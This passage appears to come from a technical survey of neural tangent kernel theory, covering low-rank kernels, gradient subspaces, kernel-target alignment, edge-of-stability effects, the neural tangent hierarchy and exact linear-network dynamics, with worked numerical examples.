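A weight matrix W multiplies a vector vᵢ for each data point i, and backpropagation computes the gradient aᵢ of the loss with respect to Wvᵢ. One step of gradient descent changes W by −η Σⱼ aⱼvⱼᵀ, so it changes Wvᵢ by −η Σⱼ (vⱼ·vᵢ)aⱼ. The immediate effect of the step depends on the gram matrix of the vectors that W multiplies. If those vectors span only three dimensions, the changes are combinations of three patterns over the data points.

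In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) extend this to all of a network's internal activations. Their global kernel describes how a gradient step changes every activation, for every input and time step. The usual NTK is the part that concerns the outputs. They prove that the global kernel factors as PKP*, where K is only the middle factor and P* is the transpose of P.

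- P* carries the errors backwards through the network to the places where weights act.
- K describes the immediate effect of changing the weights. It equals VV* ⊗ I, where the rows of V are the vectors that the weights multiply. The tensor product with the identity matrix I means that the gram matrix VV* acts separately on each coordinate of the products.
- P carries the resulting changes forward through later layers or time steps.

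The rank of the global kernel is therefore at most n times the rank of V, where n is now the number of coordinates in each product. This bound is useful only if the activity is low-dimensional. For example, a simple recurrent network (one that feeds its hidden activations back into itself at each time step) with 64 hidden units and 16 inputs has 5,120 input and recurrent weights, so the kernel's rank can't exceed 5,120. For this network n is 128. If V has its maximum rank of 80, the bound is 10,240, which is looser than the limit set by the number of weights. If V has rank 3, the bound is 384.

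Hazelden and colleagues tested the idea on a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory. The GRU had to reproduce a stimulus after a delay. At initialisation, three modes of VV* captured 95% of its variance, and the kernel was similarly concentrated. P was spread much more evenly, so in this case the kernel's low effective rank came from the activity.

This visibly affected training. With a standard initialisation, the hidden activity died away before the network had to respond, so V contained almost nothing during the response period. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data, learned only one of the three patterns in the target and then stalled. A different initialisation kept the hidden activity alive, and SGD learned all three. Shampoo and Muon, two optimisers that rescale the updates with matrices,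 also escaped the plateau from the standard initialisation, but Adam did not. A solution was therefore available from that initialisation, but SGD made almost no progress towards it.

Widening the network did not remove the restriction. Hazelden and colleagues increased the number of hidden units in a simpler recurrent network from 32 to 5,632, and averaged the kernel over those units to see which patterns over inputs and time steps it could change. The effective rank of this averaged kernel levelled off near 40. The rank of the activity doesn't fully explain this plateau, because higher-rank inputs greatly increased the activity's rank without a matching rise in the kernel's. P can also lower the effective rank, since it concentrated changes on a few rapidly growing directions when the recurrent weights were large.

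The largest language models in the paper are three pretrained Pythia transformers with 70 million to 410 million parameters. For each, the factored kernel agreed with a separate calculation to within a relative error of 10⁻⁴. This confirms that the factorisation works numerically in transformers, but it did not test whether their kernels have low effective rank.

### What low effective rank is good for

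A gap between strong and weak modes can protect a network from label noise. In the ten-class example, suppose the kernel stays fixed and training stops at time 0.1. By then, training has removed about 95% of the error in the nine modes that separate the classes, but only 5% in the tail. If one image has a wrong label, 99% of the squared length of that mistake lies in the tail, so the output for this image has moved only about 6% of the way towards fitting the mistake.

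Bowman and Montúfar cite work by Samet Oymak and colleagues that uses low effective rank to bound test error. Oymak and colleagues split the Jacobian into an information space with large singular values and a nuisance space with small ones. The network learns quickly in the information space but slowly in the nuisance space, where it tends to overfit. Stopping early can therefore help, though it leaves some real signal unlearned.

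One reason for the overfitting is how far the weights must move. Moving them a distance s along the partner direction of a mode with eigenvalue λ changes the outputs by s√λ, so to correct an error of size 1 in that mode, the weights must move at least 1/√λ. In the ten-class example, this distance is 0.18 for a mode that separates classes and 1.41 for a mode in the tail. Fitting noise in the tail requires moving the weights almost eight times as far, and that movement can also change the outputs on new data.

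Bowman and Montúfar prove that the preference for strong modes also holds outside the training set. They compare a finite network with an ideal network that has infinite width and infinite data, and whose modes are functions over all possible inputs. Up to time t, the squared difference between the two networks in the top k modes is at most ((1 − e^(−λt))/λ)² ε, where λ is the k-th eigenvalue and ε is a tolerance that depends on the width and the amount of data. For the whole function, the bound is t²ε. At time 10, these bounds have the following values.

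| Part of the function | Bound on squared difference |
|---|---|
| Modes with eigenvalue 10 or more | 0.01ε |
| Modes with eigenvalue 1 or more | 1.0ε |
| Modes with eigenvalue 0.1 or more | 40ε |
| Whole function | 100ε |

The proof uses the low effective rank of the Fisher matrix at initialisation, which means the network has far fewer effective dimensions than weights. The width can grow in proportion to the number of data points, n, whereas Du and colleagues needed a width of order n⁶. But the guarantee holds only for a limited time, and doubling that time requires about 16 times the width and 4 times the data. The theorem also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

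### Does training happen in the top subspace?

If a few directions dominate the curvature, a network may need only those directions to learn. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found evidence suggesting this in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. They measured how much of the gradient's squared length lay in the span of the Hessian's top k eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes.

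The experiments used a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. In each case, the fraction of the gradient in the top subspace started small and rose close to 1 early in training. Nearly all of the fully connected network's gradient then lay in 10 dimensions, although the network has about 90,000 weights. The top subspace changed little over long stretches of training, while the subspace of the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly.

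A small gradient descent step with learning rate η lowers the loss by η‖g‖² to first order, where g is the gradient. If nearly all of g lies in the top subspace, a step within that subspace should lower the loss almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this by changing the updates. Their main experiments used a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative. They trained each network with SGD until, on a running average, more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in the top subspace. From then on, they compared three kinds of update, recalculating the top subspace at every step.

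| Update after the switch | Training loss |
|---|---|
| Full SGD update | keeps falling |
| Only the part in the top subspace | stops falling and slowly rises in the long run |
| Only the part outside the top subspace | falls about as well as with full SGD |

If 95% of a gradient's length lies in the top subspace, the part outside has only 31% of its length (the squares of the two fractions add up to 1). Yet nearly all the training progress came from this smaller part. Training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so neither had finished learning.

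Song and colleagues explain the result with a narrow valley, the loss L = ½(1000x² + y²), which is steep in x and shallow in y. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length is along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. Once x reaches zero, only movement along y can lower the loss. Random noise in SGD repeatedly pushes the weights a short way up the steep sides, where a large gradient drives them back towards the valley floor. Most of each step undoes this noise, while a small part moves the weights along the floor.

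Further experiments support this explanation. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to gradient descent on the full dataset, the fraction of the gradient in the top subspace quickly fell to almost zero. It returned to nearly 1 when they made the opposite switch. The two methods still followed similar paths through the space of weights.

With a large learning rate η, the alignment appeared even without minibatch noise. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian rose to about 2/η, the largest value at which gradient descent is stable, and the weights oscillated across the valley in the loss. The loss again fell with updates outside the top subspace but not with updates confined to it.

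For the transformer, Song and colleagues also calculated an effective learning rate for each part of the gradient, which is the rate plain gradient descent would need to move equally far along that part. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 steps, using the full dataset.

| Optimiser | Rate in the top subspace | Rate outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
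| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, and Adam moved the weights much further outside the top subspace. Across the experiments, a higher rate outside this subspace went with faster training, which may partly explain why these optimisers work well.

The two groups' measurements are compatible. Gur-Ari and colleagues were right about where the gradient points, but when the curvature varies greatly between directions, the size of a gradient component is a poor guide to how much moving along it can reduce the loss.

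Training in some other small subspace is still possible. Song and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 in only 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. Those dimensions came from the path of a previous training run, which in the valley example would point mostly along the floor. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) also reports effective training in subspaces of a few hundred to about a thousand dimensions. Training failed in a third subspace, which the paper calls the bulk. This doesn't contradict the results of Song and colleagues, because they use "bulk" for everything outside the Hessian's top subspace, while the Jacobian paper defines its subspaces by how the trained weights respond to changes in the initial weights.

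### How many modes must a truncated kernel keep?

The dispute matters to anyone replacing the NTK with its top k modes. If we restrict a gradient step to the top k eigenvectors of JᵀJ, the outputs change by approximately −ηKₖr, where Kₖ is the kernel with only its top k modes. Under squared loss, JᵀJ is the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. So when the rest of the Hessian is small, the failed updates of Song and colleagues are close to training with a truncated kernel. Such a kernel can describe the fast early fall in the loss, but it wrongly predicts that learning then stops.

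The number of modes to keep therefore depends on how long training lasts, as well as on their share of the trace. A truncated kernel predicts no progress in a mode it leaves out, whereas training with the full, fixed kernel removes a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of that mode's initial error by time t. This fraction is below 10% while λt is less than about 0.1. In the ten-class example, ten modes are enough until time 0.2, when the error in the class-separating modes is nearly gone. By time 10, training has also removed more than 99% of the error in the tail, none of which the ten-mode kernel predicts.

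The effect of the missing progress on test error depends on what the tail contains. In the example, the tail contains only differences between images of the same class, so leaving it out could even reduce test error. On a task where rare or subtle patterns matter, as they may in language modelling, truncation could remove patterns the network needs to learn.

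## How does the kernel change as a network learns features?

A fixed kernel predicts slow progress in every mode with a small eigenvalue, but in a real network those eigenvalues can grow during training. The two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x shows how much this can speed up learning. Its training inputs are 1 and 2, with targets 1 and 2, so the correct slope is 1. Both weights start at 0.1, so the slope u = w₁w₂ starts at 0.01.

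### The time course of the two-weight network

The squared loss is (5/2)(u − 1)². With very small steps, each weight changes at a rate of 5(1 − u) times the other weight, so the slope changes at a rate of 5(1 − u)(w₁² + w₂²). The weights start equal and stay equal, which means that w₁² + w₂² = 2u and

du/dt = 10u(1 − u).

The slope u follows an S-shaped curve, u(t) = 1/(1 + 99e^(−10t)). The kernel's top eigenvalue, 5(w₁² + w₂²), equals 10u, so it grows in proportion to the slope. If the kernel stayed at its initial value, the eigenvalue would remain 0.1 and the slope would be 1 − 0.99e^(−0.1t).

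| Time | True slope | Top eigenvalue | Slope predicted by the initial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 10.0 | 0.10 |

If the kernel stayed fixed at its initial value, training would take until time 54 to get as close to the target as the real network gets by time 1. The real network starts slowly because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both start small. As the weights grow, they speed up each other's growth. At time 0.2, the eigenvalue is seven times its initial value, but the loss has fallen by only 12%.

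This kernel changes only in size. Its one strong mode is always (1, 2), and training with the fixed kernel would eventually reach the same slope. In larger networks the modes can also rotate, which changes which patterns the network learns quickly and what it outputs on new inputs.

### Kernel-target alignment

Kernel-target alignment measures how much of a kernel's strength lies along the targets. For a kernel K and a list of targets y, it is

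A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Multiplying K by a constant does not change A. The alignment is 1 only if K has a single non-zero mode and the targets lie along it, as in the two-weight network. If all n eigenvalues are equal, it is 1/√n.

The simplified ten-class kernel from the discussion of low rank falls in between. Suppose the targets are +1 for five of the classes and −1 for the other five. They lie entirely within the modes that separate the classes, which have eigenvalue 30.5, but A is only 0.12 because the constant mode has eigenvalue 230.5 and dominates ‖K‖. Researchers therefore often centre the kernel before computing A, which removes the constant mode and here raises A to 0.33. If training then multiplied the eigenvalue along the targets by ten and left the others unchanged, A for the centred kernel would reach 0.96.

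### Measurements in image classifiers

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) followed the kernel of a 20-layer residual network through 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They defined the distance between two kernels as 1 minus their normalised overlap, which is unaffected by changes in overall size. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slower, roughly constant speed. The same pattern appeared when the learning rate was constant, so the slowdown did not require reductions in the learning rate.

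Fort and colleagues also tested when the kernel becomes useful by training the real network up to a chosen epoch, linearising it there, and then training only the linearised version. Linearising at epoch 3 or 4 gave an error at least three times lower than linearising at the start. Networks linearised somewhere between epochs 30 and 90, depending on the experiment, matched full training. The comparison slightly favours the linearised networks, because Fort and colleagues stopped the linearised networks' training at the point of lowest test error.

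The first few epochs also determined which valley of the loss a network ended in. Two copies of a network that split very early and then trained on different random batches ended in separate valleys, with a barrier of higher error between them, while copies that split after two or three epochs ended in the same valley. Until about the same point, real training beat linearised training even at a very low learning rate, so large steps alone do not explain the advantage.

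In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020), Baratin, George and colleagues measured the kernel's spectrum in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They used 100 images and ten outputs, so each kernel had 1,000 rows. By the time the network fitted all its training images, the largest and average eigenvalues had grown more than a hundredfold. The large eigenvalues grew fastest, so the effective rank (the exponential of the spectrum's entropy) fell below 10% of its initial value, and the top 40 eigenvalues made up more than 70% of the trace. The kernel's centred alignment with the labels also rose.

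Seleznova (2024), in *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, attributes the class blocks in a trained classifier's kernel to this alignment.

Baratin and colleagues also gave some of the images random labels. With half the labels random, the effective rank still fell below 20% of its initial value. Under heavy label noise, it later rose again, just as test accuracy began to fall. In another experiment, they mixed 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits with 1,000 harder examples, either digits with random labels or images of Japanese characters. Alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary digits. The kernel thus adapted first to the patterns most of the data shared, which fits the common observation that networks learn such patterns before they memorise noise.

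The training method affects how much the kernel changes. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues trained the same two-layer network on the same synthetic data in four ways and compared the results with a predictor that used the initial kernel.

| Training method | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | almost unchanged | 0.364 |
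| SGD | 0.1 | almost unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | one new large eigenvalue | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | many large eigenvalues | 0.211 |
| Initial kernel only | – | fixed | 0.319 |

Only the networks whose spectrum changed beat the initial kernel. With the large SGD learning rate, the new top mode aligned with the function that generated the data. But Wang and colleagues caution that a heavy tail of large eigenvalues does not by itself cause good test performance.

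### Alignment before the loss falls

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found that the kernel's modes can rotate towards the targets while the kernel is still small and the loss has barely changed. Afterwards the kernel grows only in size. They named this silent alignment. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones, the alignment settled at about time 50, while the loss and the kernel's size began to change at about time 300. The same order appeared on CIFAR-10 images, including in a wide residual network trained with Adam.

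The explanation uses a two-layer linear network, f(x) = aᵀWx. The target function has direction β and size s, and the initial weights have a typical size proportional to σ.

1. Because the weights are small, the outputs are close to zero and the residuals stay close to −y. The gradient of the first layer, W, therefore keeps pointing along β.
2. Each layer grows in proportion to the other, so the weights grow exponentially along β and soon outweigh their random starting values. This takes a time of about 1/s, however small σ is.
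3. The loss falls only when the weights are large enough to produce sizeable outputs, at a time of about (1/s) log(s/σ²).

Smaller initial weights lengthen the gap between alignment and learning, but only logarithmically. In the two-weight network, reducing the starting slope from 0.01 to 0.0001 delays the halfway point from time 0.46 to 0.92. After step 2, the kernel entry for inputs x and x′ is proportional to xᵀ(I + ββᵀ)x′, so the kernel is proportional to the input Gram matrix plus a rank-one term along the target function.

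If the kernel changes only in scale, training still leads to a kernel regression solution. When the kernel is g(t)K, the residuals r obey dr/dt = −g(t)Kr, so g(t) acts like a changing learning rate and affects the speed of training but not the solution. In the experiments, regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the trained network's outputs on test images, and regression with the initial kernel did not.

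Silent alignment requires small initial weights and inputs that vary about equally in every direction. Atanasov and colleagues whitened their images, rescaling them to meet the second condition. Suppose instead that the inputs have variance 9 along one axis and 1 along another, and the correct function weights both axes equally. The early gradient multiplies each axis by its variance, so the first layer initially points along (9, 1), while the solution points along (1, 1). The layer must turn by about 39 degrees while the loss is falling, so the kernel's modes keep changing. On CIFAR-10 images without whitening, the final kernel matched the network less closely, but still much better than the initial kernel did.

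Depth also weakens the separation between alignment and learning. In linear networks with three or more layers, shrinking the initial weights delays both by about the same factor, so it does not widen the relative gap between them. Alignment still came first in the simulations.

### Why alignment speeds up training

With squared loss and small steps, the loss falls at the rate rᵀKr. If the outputs start near zero, r is close to −y, so the initial rate is about yᵀKy, which equals A‖K‖‖y‖². If two kernels have the same norm ‖K‖, the one with twice the alignment A therefore reduces the loss about twice as fast at first.

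In *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, Shan and Bordelon (2021) tested whether growth in the kernel's size could explain the speed of real training. They trained a ReLU network with 500 neurons in each hidden layer to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and simulated training with the initial kernel. The network learned much faster than the simulation. The simulation was still slower when they scaled the initial kernel up to the size of the final one, so the change in the kernel's modes must have contributed.

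They also studied a toy model in which each data point's gradient vector changes by gradient descent on the next step's loss, at rate γ. In this model K + γrrᵀ stays constant during training, where r is the vector of residuals. If the outputs start at zero, this constant is K₀ + γyyᵀ, where y is the vector of targets. The residuals are zero at the end of training, so the final kernel is also K₀ + γyyᵀ. The best way to change the kernel in this model is therefore to strengthen it along the targets.

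Shan and Bordelon show that deep linear networks with small initial weights end up with a kernel of the same form, apart from its overall size, with the number of hidden layers in place of γ, even though ordinary gradient descent does not optimise the kernel in this way. Deeper networks should therefore align more strongly, and their ReLU networks on MNIST did. Reducing the output scale also increased alignment and sped up training in a wide residual network. Chizat and colleagues had made the opposite change, increasing the output scale, to produce lazy training.

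In a network with several outputs, each output has its own kernel. At infinite width these kernels are identical, but in a ReLU network trained on the ten MNIST digits, each kernel became most strongly aligned with its own output's class. This specialisation depends on different classes activating different neurons. It did not appear in linear networks, where every neuron is always active.

Shan and Bordelon measured alignment only on training data, so their results explain faster training but not better generalisation. In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Canatar and Pehlevan found that high alignment on the training set does not guarantee good generalisation. They compared the feature kernels of the hidden layers in 36 residual networks on CIFAR-10. One network had almost perfect training-set alignment in its last two layers but a test accuracy of only 75.2%,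 against 94.7% for the best network. Averaging the training-set alignment over all layers raised its correlation with test accuracy from 0.53 to 0.83. Good generalisation seems to depend on what the whole network learns, so alignment in the last layer alone can be misleading.

### Learning rates and the edge of stability

Gradient descent on the full dataset often reaches the edge of stability, where the sharpness (the Hessian's largest eigenvalue) hovers near 2/η, with η the learning rate. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) trained networks from the same initial weights at different learning rates until each reached roughly the same loss. At larger learning rates, the kernel became more aligned with the training targets. This held for linear and fully connected networks, a vision transformer, two convolutional classifiers, and BERT-small,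 a language model fine-tuned on 1,024 film reviews.

Most of the increase came while the sharpness was falling. The table adds up the periods reported for three networks, leaving out a stretch when VGG-11's sharpness had levelled off.

| Network | Steps with falling sharpness | Change in alignment | Steps with rising sharpness | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 12 | +0.057 | 36 | −0.015 |
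| Vision transformer | 55 | +0.021 | 240 | −0.010 |
| VGG-11 | 9 | +0.127 | 27 | +0.016 |

Jiang and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network. Early in training, its kernel is approximately K = c²G + vvᵀ, where G is the input gram matrix, c is the size of the second layer's weights, and v lists the strength of the hidden activation for each data point. The term c²G is largest along strong patterns in the inputs. The term vvᵀ is largest along the targets once the network roughly fits its data, because the outputs are cv. If one input mode is much stronger than the rest, with eigenvalue λ₁, the sharpness is about c²λ₁. Training then goes through a repeating cycle.

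1. While the sharpness is below 2/η, both c and v grow.
2. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the error along the strongest input mode flips sign at every step and grows.
3. Once this error is large enough, c starts to shrink. But v keeps growing, because each step overshoots. If the error along the mode is e, one step changes ‖v‖² by about ηλ₁e²(ηc²λ₁ − 2), which is positive as long as the sharpness is above 2/η.
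4. The sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies away, and the cycle can begin again.

The growth in step 3 comes from an η² term that disappears when the steps are infinitely small, so a continuous-time analysis would miss it.

After the oscillation, the outputs cv are again close to the targets. Since c is now smaller, v must be larger. For example, suppose G has eigenvalues 100 and 1, the targets lie along the weaker mode with ‖y‖² = 25, and the network fits them exactly.

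| c² | Eigenvalue along the strong input mode | Eigenvalue along the targets | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 26 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 0.71 |

Halving c² roughly halves the sharpness and makes the targets the kernel's top mode. A larger learning rate η lowers the limit 2/η, so it forces c² lower.

Jiang and colleagues used the central flow to test whether falling sharpness causes the alignment. The central flow is an equation that tracks the smoothed path of gradient descent by adding a penalty on sharpness to continuous-time training. When they removed the penalty partway through, training followed a path with lower alignment, which is stronger evidence of causation than the timing alone. The proof covers only two-layer linear networks with a particular spread of input eigenvalues. With SGD the cycles are no longer distinct, but larger learning rates still gave higher alignment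 at batch sizes of 256 and 1,024.

### Can a fixed kernel account for learned features?

Trained networks often contain neurons that respond to task-specific patterns, such as cats or elements of grammar. They also support transfer learning, in which training on one task makes a related task easier to learn from little data. Both are hard to explain with a kernel that is fixed at random initialisation.

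In the infinite-width limit of Jacot and colleagues, training changes each neuron's activation by a vanishing amount. A neuron that detects cars after training must therefore have detected them before, which is very unlikely for a random neuron. Features may also be spread over many neurons, where small changes can add up. The output changes in this way, but most other combinations of neurons barely change, and the kernel that governs later learning does not change at all.

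A fixed kernel causes a problem for transfer. To learn a new target y, the network fits y − f₀ with the same kernel as before, so earlier training affects the new task only through the network's starting outputs f₀. Suppose the network has learned a function g. If the new target is 1.1g, only 0.1g remains to be learned. If the new target is −g, the network must learn −2g, twice as much as if it had started from zero, even though g and −g depend on the same features of the input. A network with learned features could keep them and mainly adjust its last layer.

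If a network's kernel changes during training, the network can start a new task with the changed kernel as well as the outputs it has learned. After learning a slope of 1, the two-weight network starts learning a slope of 2 with a kernel eigenvalue of 10. With the initial kernel, the eigenvalue would be 0.1, and the same error would shrink a hundred times more slowly at first.

A kernel predictor could match a network on every test image without containing anything that corresponds to a car detector, so a kernel description can account for how the network generalises without describing its internal parts. This is a fair answer to the argument about neurons. In silent alignment, for example, the network learns features and kernel regression still reproduces its final outputs. But that regression uses the final kernel, which training has already shaped. The answer also doesn't address transfer,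 because performance on a new task depends on the network's outputs and not only on its internal parts.

How much the change in the kernel matters depends on the task. On simple problems, where learned features may add little, initial kernels can perform almost as well as trained networks. But in experiments by Fort and colleagues, the initial kernel performed much worse than the kernel from a few epochs into training. A kernel from later in training can summarize what the network has learned well, but obtaining it requires training the network, unless a theory can predict how the kernel evolves.

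## Can training be described by gram matrices alone?

The NTK determines the next small change in a network's outputs, but not the next change in the NTK itself. To predict a whole training run without tracking the weights, we need a set of equations in which every changing quantity has an equation of its own. Physicists call finding such a set a closure problem. Linear networks have an exact solution, and infinitely wide networks have one that takes a lot of computation. For large practical networks, the evidence on whether a solution exists is mostly indirect.

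### The neural tangent hierarchy

With very small steps, the weights move in the direction −Jᵀr. By the chain rule, each entry of the NTK then changes at the rate

dKᵢⱼ/dt = −Σₖ K⁽³⁾ᵢⱼₖ rₖ,

where K⁽³⁾ᵢⱼₖ is the inner product of the gradient of Kᵢⱼ and the gradient of f(xₖ). This third-order kernel describes how a step on example k changes the NTK entry for examples i and j. It also changes during training, at a rate that depends on a fourth-order kernel, and so on. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derived this endless chain of equations for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions.

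For the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x, the slope u = w₁w₂ and the sum k = w₁² + w₂² are enough to describe the whole chain of kernels. The second-order kernel, which is the NTK, is k times the input gram matrix. The third-order kernel is 4u times the product of three inputs, and the fourth-order kernel is 4k times the product of four. Because k reappears at fourth order, the coefficients of all later kernels are also multiples of u or k.

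In general there is no such loop, and the chain is only useful if we truncate it. To do this, we keep the kernels up to some order and hold the highest one at its initial value. The table shows the effect of truncation in the two-weight network as the slope rises from 2 to 3, starting from k = 5.

| Highest kernel kept | Predicted final k | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Second order (the NTK) | 5.00 | 25% |
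| Third order | 6.40 | 4.5% |
| Fourth order | 6.68 | 0.4% |
| No truncation | 6.71 | – |

Truncation works better in wide networks. In the version with m neurons, the factors 4u and 4k become 4u/m and 4k/m. Huang and Yau prove a similar result for deep networks: apart from logarithmic factors, the kernel of order r is at most about 1/m^(r/2 − 1). The NTK therefore changes at a rate of at most about (1 + t)/m, which confirms the 1/m trend that Lee and colleagues measured but did not prove.

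Each extra kernel multiplies Huang and Yau's bound on the truncation error by roughly t/√m, where t is training time and m is the width. At width 10,000, an extra kernel therefore tightens the bound about a hundredfold at time 1 and tenfold at time 10, but doesn't improve it at time 100. To cover training until the error is small, the proof requires a width of order (n/λ)³, where n is the number of examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial NTK. With 1,000 examples and λ = 1, that is a billion neurons per layer. The required width also grows exponentially with depth in fully connected networks. Li, Luo and Yip (2020) proved in *Towards an Understanding of Residual Networks Using Neural Tangent Hierarchy (NTH)* that it grows only with the square of the depth in residual networks.

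The higher-order kernels are also very large. For 1,000 examples, the third-order kernel has a billion entries and the fourth-order kernel has a trillion. Their starting values must be computed from the initial weights. The hierarchy explains why the NTK of a wide network changes slowly, but solving it is rarely easier than training the network.

### Exact equations for linear networks

A two-layer linear network computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. The matrix E = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))xᵢᵀ measures how the remaining errors correlate with the inputs. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀE and dW₂/dt = EW₁ᵀ.

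Now let P = W₂W₁, which is the function the network computes, and take the weight gram matrices A = W₁ᵀW₁ and B = W₂W₂ᵀ. The product rule gives

- dP/dt = BE + EA
- dA/dt = PᵀE + EᵀP
- dB/dt = EPᵀ + PEᵀ.

E depends only on P and the data, so these three equations are closed. P, A and B are also blocks of a single matrix, the gram matrix of the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂ taken together. For a network with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, this matrix has 110 rows, however many hidden neurons there are. It also determines the NTK, whose entry for inputs x and x′ is xᵀAx′ + B xᵀx′ when the network has one output.

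The other two weight gram matrices, W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂, have one row for each hidden neuron. The product rule gives the same rate of change for both, W₂ᵀEW₁ᵀ + W₁EᵀW₂, so the difference

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ

stays constant throughout training. In a deeper linear network, the same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring layers. In the two-weight network this difference is w₂² − w₁², which starts at 4 − 1 = 3. The gradient step with learning rate 0.01 worked out earlier changes it to 2.9925, because the conservation is exact only for infinitely small steps.

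The conserved difference, w₂² − w₁², affects how lazy training is. In the two-weight network, k² = (w₂² − w₁²)² + 4u². If the difference is 3, learning to increase the slope from 0 to 3 raises k from 3 to 6.7. If the difference is 100, the same change in slope raises k only from 100 to 100.2. A large imbalance between the layers can therefore keep the kernel nearly constant, even in a network with one neuron per layer.

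Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the equations explicitly for the case where the inputs are whitened, the conserved difference is a multiple λ of the identity matrix, and the hidden layer is as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. In this case the equations combine into a matrix Riccati equation, whose known solution gives the outputs, the hidden representations and the NTK at every moment, for any degree of laziness. A standard random initialisation approaches the condition on the conserved difference as the network gets wider.

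If the difference is zero, P alone determines A and B. In that case W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, so PPᵀ = W₂W₁W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ = (W₂W₂ᵀ)² = B². B is therefore the square root of PPᵀ, and A is likewise the square root of PᵀP. The function that the network currently computes is then enough to predict how that function will change. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) gives the corresponding equation for P in networks of any depth, with products of weight matrices with their own transposes in place of A and B.

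### Learning one pattern at a time

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) had earlier solved a case in which the matrices separate into single numbers. With white inputs, training depends on the data only through the correlation matrix Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ. Its singular value decomposition splits it into pairs, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength s. If the initial weights line up with these pairs, each pair trains independently.

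Let a and b be the sizes of the first-layer and second-layer weights for one pair. They obey da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab), the same equations as the two-weight network. Each pair is a mode of the NTK with eigenvalue a² + b², and training conserves a² − b². If a and b start equal, the learned strength u = ab obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u) and follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as before. The table assumes that each pair starts at u = 0.001.

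| Strength s | Time to reach half of s | Time from 10% to 90% of s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2.20 |

The network learns the strongest pair almost completely before it makes visible progress on the next, so the loss falls in steps with plateaus between them. With a fixed kernel and white inputs, the error in every pair would instead start shrinking immediately, and at the same relative rate if the initial kernel weighted them all equally.

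Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random initial weights followed the predicted curves closely, although their weights were not aligned with the pairs at the start. A network with tanh activations behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

### Kernels at every pair of training times

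A non-linear activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the weight gram matrices no longer determine the outputs. Taking the width to infinity is another way to close the equations, because averages over the neurons in a layer become predictable even when individual neurons are random.

Bordelon and Pehlevan use this in their dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials. They divide the network's output by γ₀N, where N is the width and γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. As γ₀ goes to zero, their equations reduce to the fixed-kernel limit. For any positive γ₀, the hidden representations keep changing during training, even at infinite width.

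Their basic quantities are the feature kernel Φᵢⱼ(t, s), which compares the activations for example i at time t with those for example j at time s, and the gradient kernel Gᵢⱼ(t, s), which does the same for gradients. They need pairs of times because a trained weight matrix carries a record of every earlier step. It equals the initial matrix plus a sum of outer products, each combining a gradient and an activation vector from some earlier time s. When this matrix multiplies the activations at time t, the result contains inner products between activations at times t and s. For squared loss, the input to the next layer's neurons is

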